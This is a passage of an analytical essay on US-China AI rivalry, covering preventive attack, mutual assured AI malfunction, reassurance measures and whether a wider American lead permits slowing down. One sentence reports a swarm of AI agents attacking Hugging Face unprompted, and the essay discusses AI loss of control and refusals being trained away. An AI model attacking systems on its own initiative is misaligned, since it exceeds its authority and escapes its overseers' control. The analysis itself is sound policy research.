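The most direct study of preventive war over AGI is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter:

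1. The expected shift in the balance of power, which corresponds to the move from p₁ to p₂.
2. How well the available preventive strategies would work. A strike that leaves the rival's AI programme intact gains little, whatever it destroys.
3. What those strategies would cost, which is c in Fearon's model.
4. How inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect of excessive demands once the rival is stronger. Fearon simply assumes that the rising state will use its new leverage, whereas real leaders can be more or less sure of it.

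Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They found the odds highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit to whoever develops and adopts AGI first.

A related RAND exercise supports this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants advising an imaginary American government wanted a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would favour the first mover.

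Burdette and Demelash's other main finding fits the claim about China less well. They think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If American laboratories reached AGI first, the United States would therefore be the more likely attacker, and its target would be a Chinese project about to catch up.

This is consistent with Fearon's theory, because a monopolist whose rival is catching up is declining even while it has the best systems in the world. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.9 today but only 0.5 after the rival catches up, the same 40-point shift as in the table but this time against the leader. With d = 0.9 and a cost of 5, the leader's value of fighting is 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, and waiting is worth 1, so it fights. The follower did not fight when it faced an equally large shift at the same cost, because a state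 that would probably win can accept costs that would deter a state with even odds.

A leader that already has AGI also knows that the technology works and has seen some of what it can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly must act on a forecast.

The finding makes it look less likely that Beijing would start a war over a widening gap, but sabotage short of war could still be a serious risk. The comparison with a monopolist also does not show how China's behaviour would change as it fell further behind. China might become more dangerous than it is today and still be less likely to attack than an America defending a monopoly.

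The finding could also make China's fears worse. If Chinese leaders expected Washington to defend a monopoly by force, letting one form would expose their laboratories to attack, in addition to leaving them in the weaker bargaining position that Fearon describes. They would therefore have more reason to prevent it. The two dangers could make each other worse, even though the direct risk from the leader is greater.

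### Whether promises can reassure China

If Beijing fears what a stronger America might do later, the obvious remedy is to convince it that the United States would hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, examines how Washington might do this. It focuses on the fear of being "trampled", meaning that the United States would use an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival.

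They identify two obstacles to reassuring China. The first is the power shift. How America behaves under today's constraints may reveal little about how it would behave without them, and penalties that look large now may look trivial to a much richer country. The second is that intentions change. Officials leave office, so a Chinese leader who trusts the current president completely could still worry about the next one. Officials who stay may also become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

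Public promises by the United States are weak for two reasons. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it. Other governments normally punish broken promises in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage would need those dealings less. The planned US-China dialogue on AI could help each side learn what the other fears, but it cannot by itself bind a future American government.

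Spending money to prove good faith does not work either. Such spending is convincing only if an aggressive government would be less willing to do it than a restrained one. But Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive United States would gain more from avoiding a preventive war, because it would go on to exploit its advantage, so it would willingly spend the same amount.

Domestic law might reassure Beijing a little more. One proposal is to give Congress more say over any first use of force, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. The rules on covert action also let presidents limit notice to a few congressional leaders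 in extraordinary circumstances. Tighter rules would help somewhat by creating delays and potential objectors, but Beijing would know that a later Congress could repeal them.

### Sharing the gains

Fearon describes a remedy that relies less on trust. A rising state can sometimes avoid attack by limiting its own rise or handing over some of the sources of its new power. European states used to do something similar when one of them acquired territory, by letting its rivals make compensating gains.

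The worked example shows why a rising state can benefit from limiting its own rise, provided its rival can see that the limit is real. When the cost of war is 1, a rise to a 0.9 chance of winning a war leads to an immediate war, which is worth 5 to the rising state minus its own war costs. If the rising state can limit its later chance to 0.55, there is no war and it can secure a total of 6.

*Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes the most ambitious version for AI, a shared programme under multilateral oversight. If both countries had access to the most capable systems, neither would suddenly be far stronger than the other. Sharing only the proceeds, such as new medicines or part of the profits, would be easier to agree on, but the leader could stop sharing whenever it liked, so China would again be relying on a promise.

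Washington is currently doing the opposite by restricting chip exports. A government trying to preserve its lead is unlikely to give away the source of its advantage unless it becomes much more worried about how Beijing might react.

### Verified limits

The United States could limit its AI systems' capabilities or train them to refuse certain tasks, instead of sharing the systems. One proposal in *Demonstrating Restraint* is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. Ideally, a model trained this way would refuse to help attack another country.

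Beijing would have good reason to doubt such a guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply train the refusals away. China would also need to know that no secret models existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power in the United States. American laboratories would resist this inspection, partly because it could reveal how to build better models.

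Even a perfectly obedient model could be a problem. It could help scientists invent a technology that the armed forces later turned into a weapon without using AI. It might also help build a successor that lacked its restrictions. Mechanisms in the chips could prevent certain uses, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these mechanisms may be several years away.

Their more speculative ideas are meant to give the United States something to lose. It could place many AI chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids having to decide when to return a deposit, since the chips can stay abroad indefinitely. But the United States might come to have so much computing power that it would not miss them, or it might try to take them back by force. They also consider weapons that can fire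 only in response to aggression. They acknowledge that such proposals are far outside what policymakers would normally consider.

### How much reassurance would be enough

Perfect guarantees may not be necessary. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The rival may also expect to catch up later. In that case, reassurance only has to keep the rival's fear below the point at which war seems worth the risk.

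Adding uncertainty to the worked example shows roughly how much trust that takes. In the first row of the table, fighting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 1 if the rising state exploits its power. If a restrained rising state would instead leave its rival half of the benefit in every later period, waiting is worth 5.5. The declining state then prefers to wait if it thinks the chance of exploitation is below a third. If the cost of war is 3 instead of 1, that threshold rises to about 78%. So the worse a war would be for Beijing, the less it needs to trust Washington's restraint to prefer waiting.

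That is encouraging for the chances of avoiding open war, but much less so for the chances of avoiding sabotage. A small, deniable operation carries little risk, so China would need far more confidence in American restraint before it had no reason to try one.

For that reason, some of the more practical proposals don't rely on trust and instead try to make attacks less useful. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that AGI development would not depend on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry, along with better defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

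Resilience can remove the opportunity for a successful attack, but it does not remove Beijing's fear of American dominance. Resilience also takes years to build. If Beijing believed that American data centres would soon be too well protected to sabotage, it would have one more reason to act before the work was finished.

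## Whether China would fear a decisive American lead and sabotage it

A government that fears a rival's rise may prefer sabotage to war. That possibility is the basis of the 2025 proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They thought the great powers were already approaching MAIM.

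### The argument for MAIM

A state that developed superintelligence first could threaten its rivals' survival whether or not it kept control of the system. With control, it might invent new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and perhaps even stop being deterred by their nuclear weapons. If it lost control, the system could endanger every country. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project early, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to use anything from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on the infrastructure behind it. A government that foresaw this would be deterred from seeking a monopoly.

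*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which aim to disable a threat before it exists. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. But MAIM doesn't require the saboteur to survive a first strike. The victim doesn't have to know who did it either, because the prospect of losing the project is what deters a government.

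Hendrycks and Khoja were answering critics including Wildeford and Delaney, whose *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. Wildeford and Delaney concluded that MAIM lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, an attack everyone can see coming, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They were unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly reply that some of these features matter only for retaliation. The missing red line is harder to dismiss, because a state that plans to stop a project early has to decide when to act.

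Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM describes how rival states will behave by default, and that governments should work to make it more stable. Only the first claim is relevant to whether a widening gap would provoke China, because China could sabotage American laboratories even if doing so didn't lead to stable deterrence.

### One researcher's estimate

Oscar Delaney later went back to the question in his essay for IAPS. He broke the forecast into three premises and gave each a probability:

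1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%). By this he means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development (about 60%). He counts the premise as true only if the attacks cause a delay of at least six months.
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

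Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. They are one researcher's personal estimates, not based on a survey or model, and are mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

The 25% is the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, keeps the United States from reaching superintelligence alone. The chance that China would carry out damaging sabotage depends only on the first two premises, which together give 42%. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance of a delay of six months or more, but by his definition the second premise already includes that delay. The difference of 17 percentage points covers the cases in which sabotage does real damage and Washington refuses to back down. Those are the most dangerous cases, though in some of them the United States repairs the damage and carries on.

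The table changes Delaney's credences one at a time, and then two together.

| Credences for premises 1, 2 and 3 | Damaging sabotage | US backs down | US does not back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 60%, 60% (Delaney) | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| 40%, 60%, 60% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| 70%, 30%, 60% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| 70%, 60%, 30% | 42% | 13% | 29% |
| 70%, 40%, 30% | 28% | 8% | 20% |

Halving any one of the credences halves the 25%, but the effect on the danger varies. If China is less afraid, or less willing to act on its fear, every bad outcome becomes less likely. A more stubborn America makes the worst outcome more likely, unless Beijing expects the stubbornness and is deterred enough to offset it. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent when he multiplies them, but notes that China may be less willing to attack if it expects a strong response. The last row allows for this. Damaging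 sabotage is much less likely there than in the row above, but a confrontation is still more likely than in his original estimate.

On Delaney's figures, the chance that China at least attempts sabotage must be higher than 42%. That figure excludes sabotage that fails or delays American laboratories by only a few weeks, as well as sabotage carried out for some lesser reason than fear of disempowerment.

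### What nuclear weapons would still protect

James Fearon makes the best case against the first premise in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. To put China at Washington's mercy, AI would have to remove China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States would need to either destroy nearly all of those weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

Fearon considers both a successful disarming strike and an effective missile defence very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right the first time. He cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the sensors involved may be beyond any computer, however good its AI. An opponent could respond to a missile defence by changing how it delivers its weapons. After the United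 States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia began developing weapons that such defences could not stop, including a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon uses North Korea to show what a nuclear arsenal can do for a weak country. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny by comparison, yet no one can safely invade it, and America, with thousands more warheads, has not persuaded it to give up its own. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of escalation, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. China's leaders would presumably care more about their own survival than Americans would care about removing them.

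This is a strong argument against the idea that American AI would leave China open to conquest. But although nuclear weapons make North Korea too dangerous to invade, nobody considers it a great power. Delaney's first premise counts the loss of great-power status as disempowerment, and the US could inflict that on China without attacking it if the American economy grew many times faster than China's.

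Fearon also accepts that better AI could help a country seize or hold territory that is not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. Beijing might conclude that an American lead had ended its chances of taking Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also don't protect against subversion. Fearon expects AI to make influence campaigns more effective, although he thinks they would spread distrust and division rather than persuade whole populations of one view. Distrust and division alone might still frighten a ruling party.

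Even if Fearon is right, Beijing may still be afraid, because leaders act on what they believe about AGI, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection. Mueller notes that enthusiasts have promised AGI will give its owner irresistible offensive power, invulnerable defences, explosive economic growth and the means to manipulate an adversary's political system. American companies have commercial reasons to promote such expectations, and Washington has little power to dampen them. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on fitting a decade of research into a year or even a month, and argue that no state can base its security on the hope that he is wrong.

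They also assume, on thin evidence, that Chinese analysts are as alert to all this as American ones. Michael Mazarr of RAND writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that experts there do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Delaney's 70% is a forecast for the coming years, based partly on his expectation that China's awareness will grow as AI improves. A much lower figure seems right for how Chinese leaders think now.

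### Why the size of the gap matters to the premise

Delaney doesn't think China would lose everything if it reached some decisive level of AI a week after the US. If Chinese systems stay nearly as good as American ones, China has little to fear. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay agrees that the threat comes from the capability gap rather than the absolute level of either country's AI. So the MAIM argument already contains a version of the claim that a widening gap would make China more dangerous, and it implies little danger if the gap stays small.

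Some researchers expect the American lead to stay small. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time. They add that the size and durability of any temporary lead would be so uncertain that it would discourage drastic action. Their evidence for the assumption is that export controls have so far done little to stop AI from spreading.

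Whether China would respond to a widening gap depends partly on how fast it widens. China might not notice a very sudden improvement in American AI in time, and it might keep up with a slow one and have nothing to respond to. Delaney thinks an acceleration lasting months or years would be slow enough for China to see and fast enough to frighten it. Even then, Beijing would know from good intelligence what American systems could already do, but would find it much harder to predict how they would affect the balance of power.

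One motive for sabotage is the fear that an American laboratory is about to lose control of a superintelligence. Chinese leaders who believed this would have reason to stop the laboratory even if their own systems were just as good, so narrowing the gap would not remove the motive.

### From fear to sabotage

China might fear a decisive American lead and still not sabotage it. It would have a motive for sabotage, because nothing Washington promises today could bind it once it was dominant, and Delaney points out that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as threats. But he also argues that Washington might not think it worthwhile to use a decisive advantage. Even if the United States were certain to prevail over China, the attempt might put American cities at risk or take resources away from an economic boom. Beijing would have to consider both the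 chance that Washington would hold back and the danger that sabotage would provoke the confrontation it feared.

Fear of escalation is probably the strongest restraint on Chinese sabotage. Delaney lists possible attacks from cyberattacks up to the use of nuclear weapons, and he thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. Even a cyberattack has risks. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with a nuclear strike.

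Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat to show that vague warnings can work. No one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what would trigger a nuclear response. The example may be right, but it weakens their forecast, because if vague American warnings keep China from attacking the grid, they might also keep it from attacking data centres.

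Covert sabotage avoids some of this danger, but Mueller argues that an attack small enough to hide will often do too little damage to matter. Delaney's six-month threshold would therefore be quite hard to meet with operations that Beijing could hope to deny.

Researchers disagree about how much damage sabotage could do. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could easily sabotage American AI development, because it depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with lax security. Mazarr objects that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The disagreement is partly about what sabotage has to achieve. An attack on that scale might well be needed to end a national AI programme by force, but it might not be needed to delay one by a few months.

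In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects sabotage to do no more than delay AI development. Developers save copies of their models during training, so they can return to an earlier version after an attack. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen any kind of attack stop AI development altogether in an exercise, though he admits his sample is small.

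Abecassis concludes that delay is too weak a threat to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world. But a six-month interruption to American AI development would erase most or all of China's four-to-eight-month lag if Chinese laboratories kept up their pace. They might not, because some of them learn by copying American models.

### The option of following

If China acted as the fast follower Mueller imagines, it would not need sabotage as long as the United States never got far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Mueller adds that Beijing might doubt Washington's ability to control and use a private company's AGI, and so fear American success less.

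China's shortage of chips makes stealing an American model a weaker plan. China could run far fewer copies than the United States, so if the advantage came from putting huge numbers of AI researchers to work at once, it could fall behind even with an identical model. Better security at American laboratories would weaken the plan further. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests counting the theft of a model as a form of sabotage, since it also narrows the capability gap. But theft leaves the American project running and gives Washington less cause for a military response than sabotage would.

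### When to act, and on what evidence

Even a government that had decided in principle to stop a dangerous project would have to choose when to act. AI improves in small steps, so the United States could keep adding data centres and training slightly larger models without ever doing anything that clearly justified an attack, which strategists call salami slicing.

Abecassis applies seven conditions for successful deterrence to MAIM and finds its red lines the weakest part. Making a model better at programming generally also makes it better at AI research, so a rule against improving AI research ability would prohibit much ordinary work. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they often improve it considerably after the main training run. A foreign intelligence service would find the model's abilities even harder to predict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope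 that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is at least one usable line, and that deterrence works without precise lines. Laws that require people to act "reasonably", for example, still constrain them. Delaney's military example is that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that none would. If all else fails, a minor first attack can show the other side that it has gone too far.

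They are persuasive about deterrence, since an American government might well slow down because it didn't know where China's limit was. They are less helpful on when China would act. China might never do anything if no single step looks serious enough. But if it uses small attacks to communicate, as they suggest, a vague red line makes minor sabotage more likely, and probably earlier.

Then there is the matter of knowing what the other side is doing. Jason Ross Arnold describes four obstacles in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

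- Chips, computing power and data centres are easy to count, but they are poor guides to progress when much of it comes from better algorithms. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and governments can respond.
- At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, many of them at several sites, and an intelligence service would have to watch them all.
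- Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it, and each side has reason to hide its progress or lie about it.

These obstacles can lead a state to attack a harmless project (a false positive) or to miss a real attempt at superintelligence until its rival is dominant (a false negative). As an example of the first mistake, Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. Since the second mistake could be fatal, a nervous government may prefer to risk the first. It may also reason that its rival is thinking the same way and will attack unless it is attacked first.

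Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is a reasonable defence of their policy, but it gives no reassurance about what China would do. Arnold himself thinks China can monitor its rival more easily than the United States can, because American laboratories are less secure and American society is more open. China may therefore be less prone to false alarms, as long as those laboratories remain easy to spy on.

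Finally, cyberattacks between states are already common, whereas a physical attack on a rival's civilian data centre would be a shocking departure. Delaney and Hendrycks both observe that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Delaney adds that such attacks would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, though, the war would explain the attack better than the AI gap would.

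Delaney's second premise gives a single probability of 60% to China attempting sabotage and succeeding in causing a six-month delay, but the two should be estimated separately. If Chinese leaders were convinced that they faced disempowerment, they would very likely try some covert interference, so 60% looks low for an attempt. It looks high for a six-month delay, because that much damage would require either several successful operations or an attack large enough to trace, and both increase the risk that Beijing fears most.

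### Whether Washington would give way

Delaney thinks the United States would back down, for two main reasons. Most Americans do not care about dominating the world with AI but would care very much about a nuclear war, and a settlement in which both countries survived as great powers would meet most American goals. China could make backing down easier by offering to limit its own AI development, which it would probably be willing to do if it feared superintelligence enough to risk sabotage. If China sabotaged American laboratories while racing ahead, the United States would be much more likely to escalate.

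But governments under attack often become more determined. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a president who negotiated after sabotage would be accused of weakness and giving in to blackmail. Washington might also think that China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" over the years that came to little. Mazarr, Mueller and Iskander Rehman argued in an earlier critique that a government that gives in and halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has destroyed, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

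The United States could carry on by moving its AI development into hardened sites or spreading it across many locations. This would be slow and expensive, and for now its computing power is concentrated in places that are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that hardened its sites, refused inspections and ignored minor attacks would confirm its rivals' worst suspicions, and they might then consider harsher measures. Wildeford and Delaney outline the opposite policy, in which Washington hardens its laboratories, conceals their progress and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

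It also matters who would be backing down, because private companies make most of the important decisions about American AI. Delaney treats the United States as a single actor because he expects the government to take more control once attacks begin. Abecassis suggests that a government might instead let its companies continue, for fear that any interference would ruin the country's chance of winning. In that case, the companies would keep building without anyone in Washington having to decide to defy China.

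American resolve can make sabotage more or less likely. If Washington were sure that China would attack and that it would itself give way, its best choice would be not to race, or at least not visibly, and China would have nothing to sabotage. If Beijing were sure that Washington would retaliate fiercely, it might hold back. Sabotage is most likely when Beijing wrongly expects Washington to give way and Washington wrongly expects Beijing to do nothing. The poor visibility that Arnold describes makes such misjudgements more likely.

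### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller sorts ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three groups. A state can protect the projects so that an attack is likely to fail, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rival so that the rival has less reason to attack.

Protection works whatever the rival intends, but a country has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can target whichever point remains weak. Protection also deters attacks only if the attacker loses something by trying. A government that can try an operation repeatedly without losing much may not mind if most attempts fail.

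American threats of retaliation work best against the largest attacks. No one could bomb American data centres anonymously, and any government that did so would have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation. Threats are much weaker against small operations that no one can trace. Even retaliation against China's own AI industry might not deter a China that was losing the race, because it could welcome a setback to both countries. Washington would have to threaten something China valued more, and Beijing might then doubt that it would follow through. If Washington announced precisely which acts it would punish, China could do everything just short of them.

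Reassurance matters because a government decides whether to attack by comparing the consequences of attacking with those of not attacking. Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would otherwise become hopeless. He doubts Washington can do much to reassure Beijing while relations are so hostile, and advises offering benefits that continue only as long as both sides behave well.

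A country can't fully pursue all three. In particular, it can't make its data centres as safe as possible from attack and also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed. Supporters of MAIM favour leaving them exposed. They would build data centres far from towns, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They reason that a rival has less need to attack a project this year if it knows it can still stop it next year. Mueller thinks this would be difficult in practice, because the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private firms, which are unlikely to agree to become easier targets.

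Abecassis would keep the idea of deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Foreign governments can see a chip factory or a giant data centre more easily than they can judge a model, and they would have more time to respond. But both countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers, which would be a lot to ask of a US government that expects to win the race.

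Mazarr opposes any threat of sabotage. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, and that MAIM would turn first strikes into policy. He and his RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society much harder to damage.

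Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, in some fields long before others, so that no single moment threatens either country with defeat. He accepts that a sharp threshold, or a mistaken belief in one, could undermine the plan. Its third element also becomes difficult if China adopts it too. Beijing would need far more advanced chips to be confident of never falling decisively behind, and Washington is withholding them.

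Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to work however fast AI progresses, and it aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers, and it gives priority to avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, while keeping as many options open as possible. Resilience is central to it, as it is to Mazarr's plan, and has an advantage over the other tools because backup facilities and secure networks do little to threaten anyone. Mueller says much the same of the ability to trace covert attacks, which would make secret sabotage less attractive without giving Beijing a new reason for fear.

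However, Frelinger and Mueller wrote their strategy for the United States, while the fear that could lead to sabotage is China's. If China were confident that it could withstand an American breakthrough, because its networks were secure and no AI could disarm its nuclear force, it would have less reason to sabotage the laboratory that achieved it. Fearon advises making retaliatory forces more robust as first-strike technology improves, and by this reasoning the United States could benefit if China did so. Officials in Washington would find that hard to accept, having spent years worrying about the growth of China's arsenal.

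## Why a wider lead might calm the race

Many Americans who want a large lead over China agree that a race for superintelligence is dangerous, but they think the danger comes from how close the race is. They argue that if China were far behind, American laboratories could slow down when a system looked unsafe without losing their lead, and Beijing would have little reason to rush because it would have no prospect of winning. The claim about American laboratories and the claim about Beijing need separate evidence.

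### What a lead is supposed to buy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that the United States might have to pause AI development for perhaps six months while AI was rapidly improving itself, to make sure it could still control its systems. Or it might have to move much of its compute to alignment research, which is work on making AI do what its developers intend. He thought it would almost certainly do neither if it led by only two months, for fear of China overtaking it, but that a "healthy lead" of about two years would let it use some of that time to get safety right.

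Aschenbrenner also thought a wide lead would make an agreement possible. In a tight race, either country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking a treaty, so he expected any early arms control to collapse. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, because it would have no better option. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of AI racing, traces a similar, older argument about war to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He held that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the dominant country can get its way without a war and a much weaker rival would be unwise to start one.

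Even on Aschenbrenner's account, a growing lead would be dangerous until the outcome was clear, and calming only after that. He believes a lead of a couple of years could let the United States destroy China's nuclear deterrent, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. He expects strong incentives to disable rival data centres before one country pulls irreversibly ahead, and he wants the deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. Beijing would also be relying on a promise of non-interference from a government that would soon be able to break it safely, which is the commitment problem again.

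Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the argument a new form in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. But in a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that democracies' ability to slow down is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than that.

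Amodei treats the US lead as time that can be used to slow down. A lead of four to eight months would not cover even a one-year delay, which helps explain why he wants both to slow frontier AI development and to hold China back. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also repeated that the United States should maintain export controls while seeking to coordinate with China on safety.

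### Whether slowing down uses up the lead

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's budget is larger than it looks because the important American advantage is in compute, which he puts at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speed-up is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. Even if China caught up, American laboratories could match its pace with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety, security and running their models.

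ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, begins with Chinese laboratories' dependence on American ones. It cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much compute, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The measured lead is six or seven months, and according to the same estimate, distillation accounts for the difference. The essay uses the word "drafting" instead, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. Chinese laboratories also wait for training data to become cheaper and copy methods that Americans have already shown to work.

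If this is right, slowing the leader also slows the follower. Suppose American laboratories held back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change. Restricting the compute that American laboratories could use for research would narrow the gap more, although according to the essay the United States would probably still keep its lead.

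Both arguments use past trends to convert compute into research speed, and those trends may not last. Both also depend on export controls continuing to work, and Parrack accepts that the lead means little if China can steal the best models overnight. But if the arguments are even roughly right, the current lead is already large enough for American laboratories to be considerably more cautious than they are now. Parrack notes that accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time.

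### How far ahead is enough

Some people in Washington wanted tighter export controls and measures against distillation so that the United States would feel comfortable slowing down, but they could not tell Qian how large a lead would be enough. Amodei's answer is to keep the lead "as large as possible", which doesn't specify when slowing down should begin either. Qian concludes that the obstacle is largely psychological, because how far ahead Americans think they should be depends on how threatened they feel. They could therefore keep arguing that the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, however large its lead.

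A defender of the budget view could reply that it needs no final target, because each extra month of lead can be used for safety. That reply works only if someone uses the time that way. Some ways of widening the lead also make the original danger worse. One that Qian lists is recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow.

Trump, however, said that the United States was ahead and opposed slowing down because it had to stay ahead, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). A president who thinks this way will not become more cautious just because the lead grows from six months to 12.

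A lead over China also does not reduce competition among American companies. A laboratory that held back a model for six months could lose customers to an American rival. Amodei's plan includes coordination between companies in democratic countries for this reason, though he notes that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need government support. Other developers may be less interested in restraint. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

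A larger lead would benefit a careful American government by giving it more room to act, but there is much less reason to think a lead would make the government careful.

### What happens to the follower

Several formal models describe how competitors in a dangerous race choose between speed and safety. An early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, relates teams' safety precautions to their research ability, their enmity towards one another and what they know about their rivals. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write that this model identifies changes that make disaster less likely, but doesn't address why teams invest in the race at all.

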